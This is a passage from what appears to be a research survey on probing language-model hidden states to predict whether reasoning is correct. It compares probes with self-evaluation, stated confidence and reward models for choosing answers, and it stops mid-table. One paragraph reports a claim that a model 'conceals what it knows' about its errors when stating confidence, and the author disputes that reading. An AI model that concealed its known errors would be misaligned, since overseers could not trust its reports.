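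The result may also be specific to this task and model. Kirin repeated the test on 2,000 GSM8K problems, reading the first 96 tokens. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). This doesn't show an effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. In the logic test on another version of Ouro, the figure was 57% of 102 pairs, which is also inconclusive. Most of the prefixes that Kirin inspected from that model contained little reasoning, because the model was still generating extra answer options.

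### Attempts to use the signal

Kirin also tried to use probes to improve the model's answers. A probe that read everything up to the final-answer line helped decide which answers to withhold. When the system withheld 30% of its answers, accuracy on the rest was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with length and token confidence. The early probe did not measurably improve these decisions once all four answers were finished and their agreement was known. When choosing one of four finished answers, a probe picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector based mainly on length and whether the answer was complete did so for 35.

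None of the attempts to make the model generate better answers worked:

- Kirin chose directions to add to the hidden states in seven ways, and none consistently raised the success rate. The most elaborate method used reinforcement learning and scored well in training. On 12 new tasks its success rate was 47.9%, compared with 45.8% for a random direction.
- Perturbing copies of the model's state and letting each continue found a correct answer in 61% of cases. Drawing the same number of ordinary samples found one in 75%, though this test had only four tasks.
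- Giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard did not clearly beat assigning the same loops at random, at any of 19 budgets.
- Training a small add-on to respond to a direction raised success by 0.8 percentage points when Kirin applied the direction. With an add-on trained on shuffled signs, success fell by 1.1 points, and the difference was within the noise.

These experiments are only weak evidence that the early signal is useless for control, because they were small and used steering directions from older probes, not from the probe that reads the first 48 tokens.

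### Measurement errors

Kirin's paper corrects several mistakes in its earlier versions, all of which could easily occur in other studies. For example, the original test let the probe read conclusions the model had already stated, so the paper no longer describes its result as a prediction made before the answer.

On GSM8K, the researcher cut a solution short only if it mentioned the correct number, so a probe that detects input length could partly recover the label from the cut.

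Because of the 224-token limit, the original procedure also marked 747 of 2,400 GSM8K answers as wrong although the model was right. A test with the same limit would not expose the problem, because its labels would be wrong in the same way.

Related examples can also end up in both the training and test data. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random. A probe can memorise an item's usual label and use it when another row from the same item appears in the test data. In a later version, some identification numbers referred to more than one problem, which caused a similar overlap. A probe for ranking answers picked one of the best candidates 67% of the time on that split, and 63% on a split without the ambiguous items.

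The effect of sharing problems between training and validation data varies in size. Subhnil and colleagues trained their probe once with a random split of traces, which left 97.6% of the validation traces sharing a problem with the training data, and once with a split by problem. The AUROC was 0.817 with the overlap and 0.809 to 0.814 without it. With about 36,000 problems and usually four traces for each, their probe evidently gained little from the overlap. A probe trained on a few hundred problems might gain more.

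Two of Kirin's errors were in how answers were compared. One scorer compared pairs of answers and saw them in random order during training, but the test always put the better answer first, so a preference for the first position looked like good judgement. Scoring each pair in both orders removes this advantage.

The other error weakened the baseline. Kirin combined 24,576 hidden-state values with a few surface features, then compressed them together using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The surface features received about 0.01% of the weight, so they had almost no effect on the combined probe. The corrected version compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

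### Controls for a sound study

The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the probe should beat |
|---|---|
| It predicts which problems the model will fail | Question length, wording and known difficulty |
| The reasoning so far adds information | A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt |
| Hidden states reveal more than the text | A strong classifier trained on the same text |
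| It can choose among attempts at one problem | Chance, length and token confidence, within questions |
| It forecasts an answer instead of checking one | The same baselines, on text with no stated answer |

All attempts at a problem should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, whatever claim is being tested. The rule for cutting the text should not use the correct answer, and unfinished attempts should have their own category. Confidence intervals should come from resampling problems rather than single attempts, because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

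Within-question tests also need enough problems with mixed results. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, the chance that four attempts include both correct and incorrect answers is 88% when p is 0.5, but only 19% when p is 0.95. Sampling 16 attempts would raise the 19% to 56%. In practice, the share of problems with mixed results can be much lower, because errors cluster on a few hard problems. In Kirin's GSM8K test, about 95% of the answers were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, well over 200 should have had mixed results, but only 93 did.

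Pooling the pairs gives some problems far more influence than others. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem with eight successes and eight failures contributes 64 pairs, while one with 15 successes and one failure contributes 15. Studies should report the average AUROC per problem as well as the pooled figure.

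## Probes compared with the model's own judgement

Prompting a model to judge whether its own reasoning is going well, called *self-evaluation*, is simpler than training a probe. It needs no labelled traces, and most forms need no access to hidden states. A probe is worth training only if it predicts success better than self-evaluation or does so with less computation.

### Forms of self-evaluation

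In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate its own partial solutions to the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The model wrote each solution one equation at a time. After each equation, they used a separate prompt to have it rate the chance of reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Before giving a rating, the model could try a few combinations, such as 5 + 5 + 14, or note that the numbers were too small. They collected three ratings for each partial solution and kept the best five solutions at every step.

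This search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 4%, and with 100 ordinary attempts per game, at least one attempt succeeded in 49% of games. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation, so an early check could have detected many failures. But the experiment introduced the search and the ratings together, so these figures don't separate their contributions.

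The drawback of using the model's own ratings is that it has to generate new text for each one. A beam search with 25 candidates per step, like the one Ni and colleagues use, would need 75 extra generations at every step if the model rated each candidate three times. A probe would need 25 scores, all from hidden states the model has already computed.

Several other methods need less text. For the *truth question*, from the study by Kadavath and colleagues, researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True" as the score. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model gave to the words of its solution as it wrote them. A further baseline is agreement among samples, which measures how often repeated attempts reach the same answer, although the model makes no explicit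 judgement.

| Method | Extra computation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Written review | From a sentence to a page of text | Text |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text |
| Truth question | One token | Token probabilities |
| Probability of the words written | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among N samples | N full solutions | Text, with answers that software can compare |
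| Probe | Almost none | Hidden states and labelled traces |

### A direct comparison

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues compared a probe with most of these methods. They had Qwen2.5-3B solve 100 MATH problems and trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the end of each trace. They tested how well each method identified wrong solutions to 200 other problems.

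| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 |
| Truth question | 0.721 |
| Direction found without labels | 0.718 |
| Probability of the words written | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

With 200 problems, the standard error is roughly 0.015 for the probe, 0.03 for agreement and 0.035 for the truth question. The probe's lead is much larger than sampling error, but the differences among the last four methods are not. The fourth method also reads hidden states, but it uses no correctness labels and does no better than the truth question. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels.

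Stated confidence did badly because it hardly varied. It averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one example, the model was calculating how much milk a farmer collects in a week and multiplied the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe estimated the probability of an error at 0.93. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it knows. A simpler explanation is that its training never taught it to base its confidence rating on the information the probe uses.

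The result for the 3-billion-parameter model is also the best of the five that the paper reports on new problems. AUROC was 0.724 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.737 for the 7-billion one, 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.852 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The paper gives self-evaluation baselines only for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the size of the probe's lead on the others is unknown.

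For some larger models, the only reported results come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which was also used to choose the best layer. The highest figure, 0.977, comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's low success rate suggests that some failures had little to do with mathematics. The length limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens may have cut off some solutions, and a probe could easily recognise an unfinished solution from its last token.

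Yuan and colleagues also claim that the first step alone gives 98% of the full trace's performance. They divided the first step's AUROC of 0.787 by the full trace's 0.800, both from the 89 examples mentioned earlier, not by the 0.953 from the main comparison. The 95% interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so its true performance could be well below 0.800. Dividing one AUROC by another is also misleading, because a random score, with an AUROC of 0.5, would count as 63% of the full trace's performance. For the reasoning model, the first step's AUROC was only 0.686.

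### Detection without better answers

Yuan and colleagues' probe detected errors well, but it did not help them choose among solutions. They sampled 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe scored as least likely to be wrong.

| Model | Random choice | Probe | Majority voting | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

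The probe's high AUROC partly reflects problem difficulty. On the same problem, the 3-billion model's wrong traces scored 0.55 standard deviations higher for error than its correct ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the corresponding within-question AUROC is

Φ(0.55 / √2) ≈ 0.65

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To win a best-of-12 selection, a correct solution has to beat every wrong one, and with a score this noisy one of the wrong solutions will often come first. Majority voting uses all 12 answers, and a single misleading score cannot decide the result.

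Repair failed for a different reason. When each model reviewed every solution and corrected any errors it found, each model's accuracy fell by three percentage points. When the software requested a review only of wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just one point, so even a perfect error detector would have helped this kind of self-correction very little.

Changing the hidden states did not reliably improve accuracy either. Subtracting the probe's error direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength of the subtraction. The team also took problems the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and patched states from correct traces into new attempts. With the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the new attempt's states cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending them equally with the patched states cut it to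 zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and does not cause the errors. The steering results fit this view, but the patching results are weak evidence for it, because a patch that makes the output incoherent would lower accuracy whether or not the signal causes errors. In experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues, however, patched states often led to correct answers. Subtracting the error direction on the mixed-result problems also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a test with 15 problems, in which case the gain is only two problems.

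### Comparisons on other tasks

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared self-evaluation with a more powerful predictor, which they called an "estimator". It predicts correctness from a hidden state, but it is a second full-size model fine-tuned for this task, so it is closer to a reward model than to a small probe. For one version of stated confidence, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to give both a correct answer and an accurate confidence. The table shows AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The trained methods used only mathematics problems for training.

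| Method | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | 0.862 | 0.684 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.709 | 0.576 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Truth question | 0.490 | 0.645 |

The truth question does no better than chance on mathematics but comes close to the estimator on other tasks. On those tasks, the estimator and trained stated confidence tied at 0.616 with a Llama model, but stated confidence had the lower Brier score (0.219 against 0.235).

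Several earlier studies found that models trained to state their confidence outperformed separate estimators. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the estimators overfitting. When they kept training an estimator on one set of questions, its Brier score on other tasks worsened from 0.184 to 0.258, even though it continued to improve on the training data. Testing only the final version of an estimator can therefore understate how well it could have performed with less training.

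Results for smaller probes are mixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes beat stated confidence in three domains, but only modestly in mathematics. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that calibration gains from probes and similar add-ons did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions, while a model trained to state its confidence did well. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six code models and found no consistent advantage for probes over the models' own confidence. These were diffusion models, which refine a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

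### Why stated confidence differs from internal signals

Models that haven't been trained to state their confidence tend to state high confidence whatever they have written. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. On the same questions, probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence was near chance. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence on a hard multiple-choice exam was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the models' token probabilities.

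A model's stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or as a choice between answering and passing. Formats that measure the same thing should give strongly correlated results, and the team set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

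The choice to pass shows the inconsistency most clearly. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. With probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which is positive when p is above 2/3. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer. Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 gave a confidence of 90 or more, but on 26.8% of those questions the model passed when it had the choice.

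The raw stated and internal signals had a correlation of just 0.086. Ghosh and colleagues then compared the signals after calibration, on 842 questions, by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error measures poor calibration, and resolution measures how well a signal separates questions with different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, which was 28.15%, so it equals 0.2815 × 0.7185 ≈ 0.202 for all three signals.

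| Signal | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence is well calibrated here only because it stays close to the overall success rate. Agreement among sampled answers is the least well calibrated but has about twice the resolution, which gives it the best Brier score. The probe comes close to that score without generating any samples. However, it was trained to predict from the question alone whether the model's answers would disagree, so it does not evaluate reasoning. At the earliest layer where it became informative, the probe failed to beat a classifier based on the question's wording in half of the 24 usable model-task combinations.

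Stated confidence may partly measure the model's willingness to stand by an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, and later decide whether to submit or withhold the answer. When models stated their confidence on a labelled scale, it predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities showed little or no such gap in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

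This gap could arise because a model withholds answers whenever its confidence is below a cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that one linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B could predict the model's accuracy and another could predict its stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. This is consistent with accuracy and stated confidence being separate signals, but the probes' scores could still be correlated if the hidden states vary along both directions together.

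Probes trained on correctness may pick up the model's own judgement, because the two usually agree. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases where they conflict. For each question, Lu took one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, asked the model whether each was right, and kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both verdicts. A direction built from the difference between clearly correct and clearly wrong answers often scored wrong answers that the model accepted higher than correct answers that it rejected.

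This happened in four models of up to 14 billion parameters. When Lu applied directions learned from mathematics to film trivia, and vice versa, the component associated with the model's judgement transferred every time, while the component associated with actual correctness did not. The test selects unusual cases, so it doesn't show how often probes make this mistake, but it suggests that probes succeed on new tasks partly by detecting the model's judgement of its answer.

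Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar problem in conversations about factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on first answers gave higher scores both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to a correct one, so the score followed the answer the model settled on. Results for Llama-3-8B partly supported this, but four other models did not show the pattern on questions left out of the probe's training.

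### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

If a probe's confidence is better calibrated than the confidence a model states, researchers can train the model to state the probe's score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, to do this on factual questions. The linear probe reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. Across four sets of questions, its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence.

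They sampled 20 traces for each training question and replaced the confidence in each trace with the probe's score. For example, Qwen had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the confidence to 66 and left the rest of the trace, including the wrong answer, as it was. They then used another language model to filter out traces whose wording no longer matched the new number, and fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

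On question sets outside the training data, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on traces with their original confidence left the error at 0.522, so the improvement comes from the new confidence values. A model can evidently learn to state its confidence much more accurately without using a probe when it answers. Models may not do this already partly because reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers, which gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer.

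An alternative is to train the model to state its measured success rate on each question. For the training questions, the measured rates were more accurate than the probe's scores, but training on them led to a calibration error of 0.227 on the new question sets. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from information already in the model's hidden states. The measured rates also include differences between questions that are not reflected in those states, and the model can only memorise these differences.

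The method improves confidence estimates for a question more than for a particular attempt at it. The probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, and choosing the answer with the highest score did about as well as majority voting. Giving all traces of a question the same average score in training reduced the calibration error further, to 0.099. The probe also misses errors that the model makes consistently. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the average probe score was still 0.67. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores were no longer reliable as probabilities.

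### Self-evaluation with more computation

A probe makes one small calculation, whereas a model can spend more time reasoning about whether its work is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROCs averaged over three mathematics tasks. Between the fewest samples and the most, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 for the model's stated confidence, from 0.71 to 0.79 for agreement between samples, and from 0.84 to 0.88 for the two combined. The method needs no training, and these figures are similar to those of many probes, although the models and problems differ.

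Self-evaluation can also improve when the model compares solutions instead of rating each separately. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that separate ratings often fail because too many solutions get the top score. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of 16 candidates a perfect score of 10, and the chosen one was too slow. When the model compared the candidates in pairs, it preferred a faster, correct solution.

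Comparing all 16 candidates would take 120 pairs, so *V1* runs a tournament. It first makes sure that every candidate has enough opponents, then matches candidates with similar results. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and the weight of the result depends on the difference:

w = |r₁ − r₂| / 9

with a small minimum for near-ties. A solution that wins 9 to 3 and loses 5 to 6 has a win with weight 0.67 and a loss with weight 0.11, so its overall score is 0.67 / 0.78, or 0.86.

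With 16 candidates per problem, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of programming contests using this method, compared with 66.1% using separate ratings. On a mathematics competition, the gain was 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 64 model calls for generating and checking solutions, its average accuracy on programming tasks was about 45% when comparing pairs and 33% with separate ratings. The method also works with models whose hidden states are unavailable. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% of 300 real software bugs when it chose among eight of its own patches this way, 28.3% when it used separate ratings, and 26.3% when it used its first patch.

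Programming is an important case because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so simple majority voting does not work. A tournament for 16 solutions uses up to 48 model calls, and the model reads two solutions in each call. Singh and colleagues did not compare their method with a probe.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that seeing the reasoning behind an answer could mislead a model about whether the answer was correct. The effect was similar whether the model was judging its own answer or another model's, so it does not seem to depend on a preference for its own work.

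Training can make written checks much shorter. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model learned to solve problems and judge its solutions at the same time. It caught 80.6% of its wrong solutions on a set of olympiad problems, though this figure means little without the share of correct solutions it rejected. On MATH500, the median solution took 815 tokens and the median judgement took 84, so checking a finished solution once adds about 10% to its length. A check of that size after each of ten steps would add 840 tokens, roughly doubling the text.

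## Choosing among candidate steps and solutions

A probe can improve a model's answers by choosing among solutions or steps the model has already written. Best-of-N chooses among finished solutions, and beam search chooses after every step.

### The two procedures

In best-of-N, the rule that combines the step scores can decide which solution wins. Suppose there are two solutions of three steps each:

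| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.70, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The mean selects A and the minimum selects B.

Beam search keeps the best K versions of the first step, scores M continuations of each, keeps the best K of those, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. The system then returns the solution with the highest score. With K = 1 and the first steps from the table, beam search would keep A's, which scores 0.95, over B's, which scores 0.70, and the model would never write the rest of B. But the model would write several versions of A's third step, and one of them could replace the weak one. Best-of-N finishes every solution it starts, but it can't replace a weak step this way.

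With the 25 candidates per step that Ni and colleagues use, beam search generates about 250 steps for a ten-step solution, as much text as 25 full solutions, but only five solutions reach the end. All five may descend from the same early step, in which case they share any mistake in it.

### The highest score is often too high

Picking the highest-scoring solution favours solutions that the probe overrates. This can happen even when the probe's AUROC is high, because AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and wrong solutions, while best-of-N depends only on the very top of the ranking. Suppose half of a model's solutions are wrong, and the probe scores 2% of the wrong ones above every correct solution but ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is then 0.98. Each sample has a 1% chance of being one of the overrated errors, so best-of-4 returns such an error 4% of the time, and best-of-64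 does so 47% of the time.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which a verifier accepts a correct solution with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Let p be the chance that a sampled solution is correct. If the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random, its chance of success is

S_N = (τp / a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N], where a = τp + f(1 − p)

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, and the fraction is the chance that an accepted solution is correct. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, four samples give a success rate of 48%, compared with 59% for a perfect verifier. With 32 samples, the perfect verifier succeeds almost always, but the imperfect one has levelled off at 69%. On a harder problem with p = 0.02, the same imperfect verifier cannot exceed 16%, however many samples are drawn.

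*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and shows how quickly errors erase the benefit of a verifier. A single solution is correct 20.9% of the time, and majority voting over 32 solutions reaches 45.5%. Using a perfect verifier to choose among 32 solutions reaches 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random lowers this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 28.7%, well below majority voting.

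Random flips are also a mild kind of error, because a second verdict could correct them. But scoring a solution again with a probe does not help, because the probe gives the same hidden states the same score every time.

Choosing the highest-scoring solution can also harm calibration. If eight solutions each have a 60% chance of being correct and their scores scatter around 0.6, the highest score will be well above 0.6. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that this harm can happen even when the verifier's ranking contains no noise. A researcher who wants to report the selected solution's score as a probability should therefore recalibrate it on solutions selected the same way.

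### ReProbe and the detection of wrong steps

Ni and colleagues made the most extensive comparison between a probe and process reward models. They trained their probe, ReProbe, on mathematics traces with steps labeled by either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the trace. They tested one version that reads hidden states and another that reads attention weights and token scores. The second version took 32 GPU-hours to train, compared with four for the hidden-state version, because extracting attention weights rules out the fastest software.

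They then tested how well each method found wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B. Three datasets cover mathematics, three cover planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two cover question answering. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve.

| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and questions | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
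| ReProbe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Best 7-billion-parameter reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probability of the words written | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Truth question | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |

Asking the model whether a step is true works barely better than chance. The reward model does slightly better than the probes in mathematics overall, because of its results on GSM8K and on ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs. On MATH, the best probe scores 0.558 and the reward model scores 0.531.

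The probe's advantage outside mathematics is surprising, because its training problems were all mathematical. On the planning tasks it averages 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the reward model and 0.53 for chance. The question-answering result is weaker evidence, because Ni and colleagues used some examples from both question-answering datasets to decide which version of the probe to keep. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels, which could have favoured a probe trained on its judgements, but the self-labelled probe did better. The test also pools steps from different problems, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising hard problems.

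The order changes with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the generating model, where the best reward model averaged 0.474 and the probe averaged 0.448. This probe was an attention version trained on labels from Qwen3-8B. On planning and question answering alone, the probe and the reward model were almost equal.

Training on more varied problems helped. Ni and colleagues trained the attention version separately on two sets of 2,000 questions, with three traces per question. The average area was 0.507 with questions chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and 0.461 with similar ones.

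Probes and reward models also make partly different mistakes. On MATH, one reward model had an area of 0.586 and the attention version of the probe had 0.529, while a logistic regression on both scores reached 0.613. Another combination uses less compute by running the probe on every step and calling the reward model only when the probe's estimate of an error exceeds a threshold. On MATH, this skipped about 56% of the reward model's work without lowering the area. This may be the most practical use of a probe for anyone who already runs a reward model.

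### From better detection to better answers

Finding more wrong steps did not improve accuracy much. For best-of-N, Ni and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem in mathematics and question answering, and five in planning. Averaged over the eight datasets, a single attempt was correct 59.8% of the time. The best reward models raised this to 61.5%, and the best version of ReProbe to 62.8%. At least one sample was correct for 75.8% of problems, so ReProbe gained three of the 16 percentage points available. The 75.8% is the average of the paper's eight results, although the paper prints 72.1%.

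The attention version with labels from DeepSeek-R1 did best here, although it had been slightly worse than the leading reward model at finding wrong steps. Ranking scorers by how well they find wrong steps therefore does not reliably predict which will choose the best answers.

Beam search produced larger gains. The next table compares the hidden-state probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels with the reward model that did best in beam search. Ni and colleagues did not report beam search results for meeting planning.

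| Dataset | One attempt | Best-of-N, probe | Beam search, probe | Beam search, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.4% | 92.7% | 86.8% | 89.8% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 96.1% | 98.8% | 80.4% |
| ProofNet | 74.1% | 74.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Trip planning | 8.1% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| Calendar planning | 23.5% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| StrategyQA | 86.8% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| ScienceQA | 92.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 91.2% |
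| Average | 67.6% | 69.9% | 76.6% | 71.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from ProofNet, calendar planning and StrategyQA. Some of it must come from generating more text, since beam search here generates two and a half to five times as much as best-of-N. A language model grades the answers on every dataset except GSM8K, so part of the gain on proofs could come from the grader marking more flawed proofs as correct.

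Ni and colleagues tried beam search with six scorers on MATH, and each time it did worse than a single unguided attempt. One possible reason is that their probe estimates whether a step is valid, not whether it helps solve the problem. A search that always prefers the step most likely to be valid can accumulate true but useless statements, like 6 × 4 = 24 in the earlier number puzzle.

The results are weaker when the model reasons at length in its native thinking mode. ReProbe detected wrong steps slightly better than the best reward model for Qwen3-1.7B (0.447 against 0.427) but not for Qwen3-32B (0.585 against 0.613). On GSM8K, its area for the larger model was only 0.535, against 0.930 for the reward model. In best-of-10 with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. Choosing the solution with the highest token probability, which needs no training, also gave 60.6%,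 and the best reward model gave 63.0%. The probe was trained only on traces of up to 1,024 tokens, so it may work less well on longer ones.

The probe is still faster. It scored 500 MATH solutions in 13 or 14 seconds, while the two strongest reward models took 34 and 37 seconds, so the probe is less than three times as fast as either. The slowest model tested took more than eight minutes despite having only 1.5 billion parameters, and its slowness is due more to its software than its size.

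### Training a probe to rank

ReProbe learns to label steps, and nothing in its training rewards it for putting one solution above another. *HSRM* trains a 2-million-parameter probe directly for the comparison that best-of-N makes. It samples 64 solutions to each training problem, and for every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j it adds the loss

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s is the probe's score for the whole solution. The loss is 0.31 if the correct solution scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Features of the question that add the same amount to every score cancel out. Problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails contribute nothing, so very easy and very hard problems are wasted.

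In best-of-8 selection with four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, this probe matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. It nearly equalled a 7-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K, but the reward model did better on MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. In a test of different inputs, a text-only verifier had a within-question AUROC of only 0.519. This low score may be due more to the small text model than to a lack of information in the text, because Kirin's fine-tuned text classifier ranked attempts at the same logic question about as well as the probe did.

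### Guiding the search with other signals

Some researchers steer the search with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected correct and incorrect versions of the next step for the same prefix and trained a classifier on each head's output. The best heads, mostly in the middle layers, distinguished the two with up to 85% accuracy. A logistic predictor combines these heads into a confidence, and the search adds the candidate step with the highest value of

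0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × average probability of the step's tokens

A step with a confidence of 0.45 and an average probability of 0.85 scores 0.65. It ranks below a less fluent step with a confidence of 0.90 and an average probability of 0.70, which scores 0.80.

The gains over majority voting are small. Across five datasets, the method's average accuracy was 53.3% against 52.7% for majority voting with Llama 2 7B, 58.7% against 57.2% with the 13-billion-parameter version, and 71.5% against 70.6% with the largest. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method reached 77.6% and search with a process reward model reached 77.5%. Choosing candidates at random did much worse, often worse than ordinary reasoning, so the combined score helps. But random choice ignores both the token probability and the confidence, so this comparison does not show how much the confidence contributes.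 Chen and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model revise any step with a confidence below 0.5, which raised its average from 53.3% to 53.7%.

A different way to use a search is to keep many branches and combine their answers. Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, start by letting the model try ten different first tokens. A linear classifier scores the branches from the model's activations and keeps three. Two more rounds extend the surviving branches by 20 tokens at a time, again with ten candidates each, and the model then completes every branch by always taking the most probable token. The value of an answer is the sum of the final scores of all branches that reach it. If one branch with a score of 0.9 gives 12, and two branches with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 15, the system returns 15. (The scores are the classifier's totals before the sigmoid, so they can be negative, and a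 branch with a negative score then counts against its own answer.)

On GSM8K, the ways of choosing an answer from the same tree compare as follows:

| Model | Best single branch | Majority voting | Summed scores | Correct answer somewhere in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
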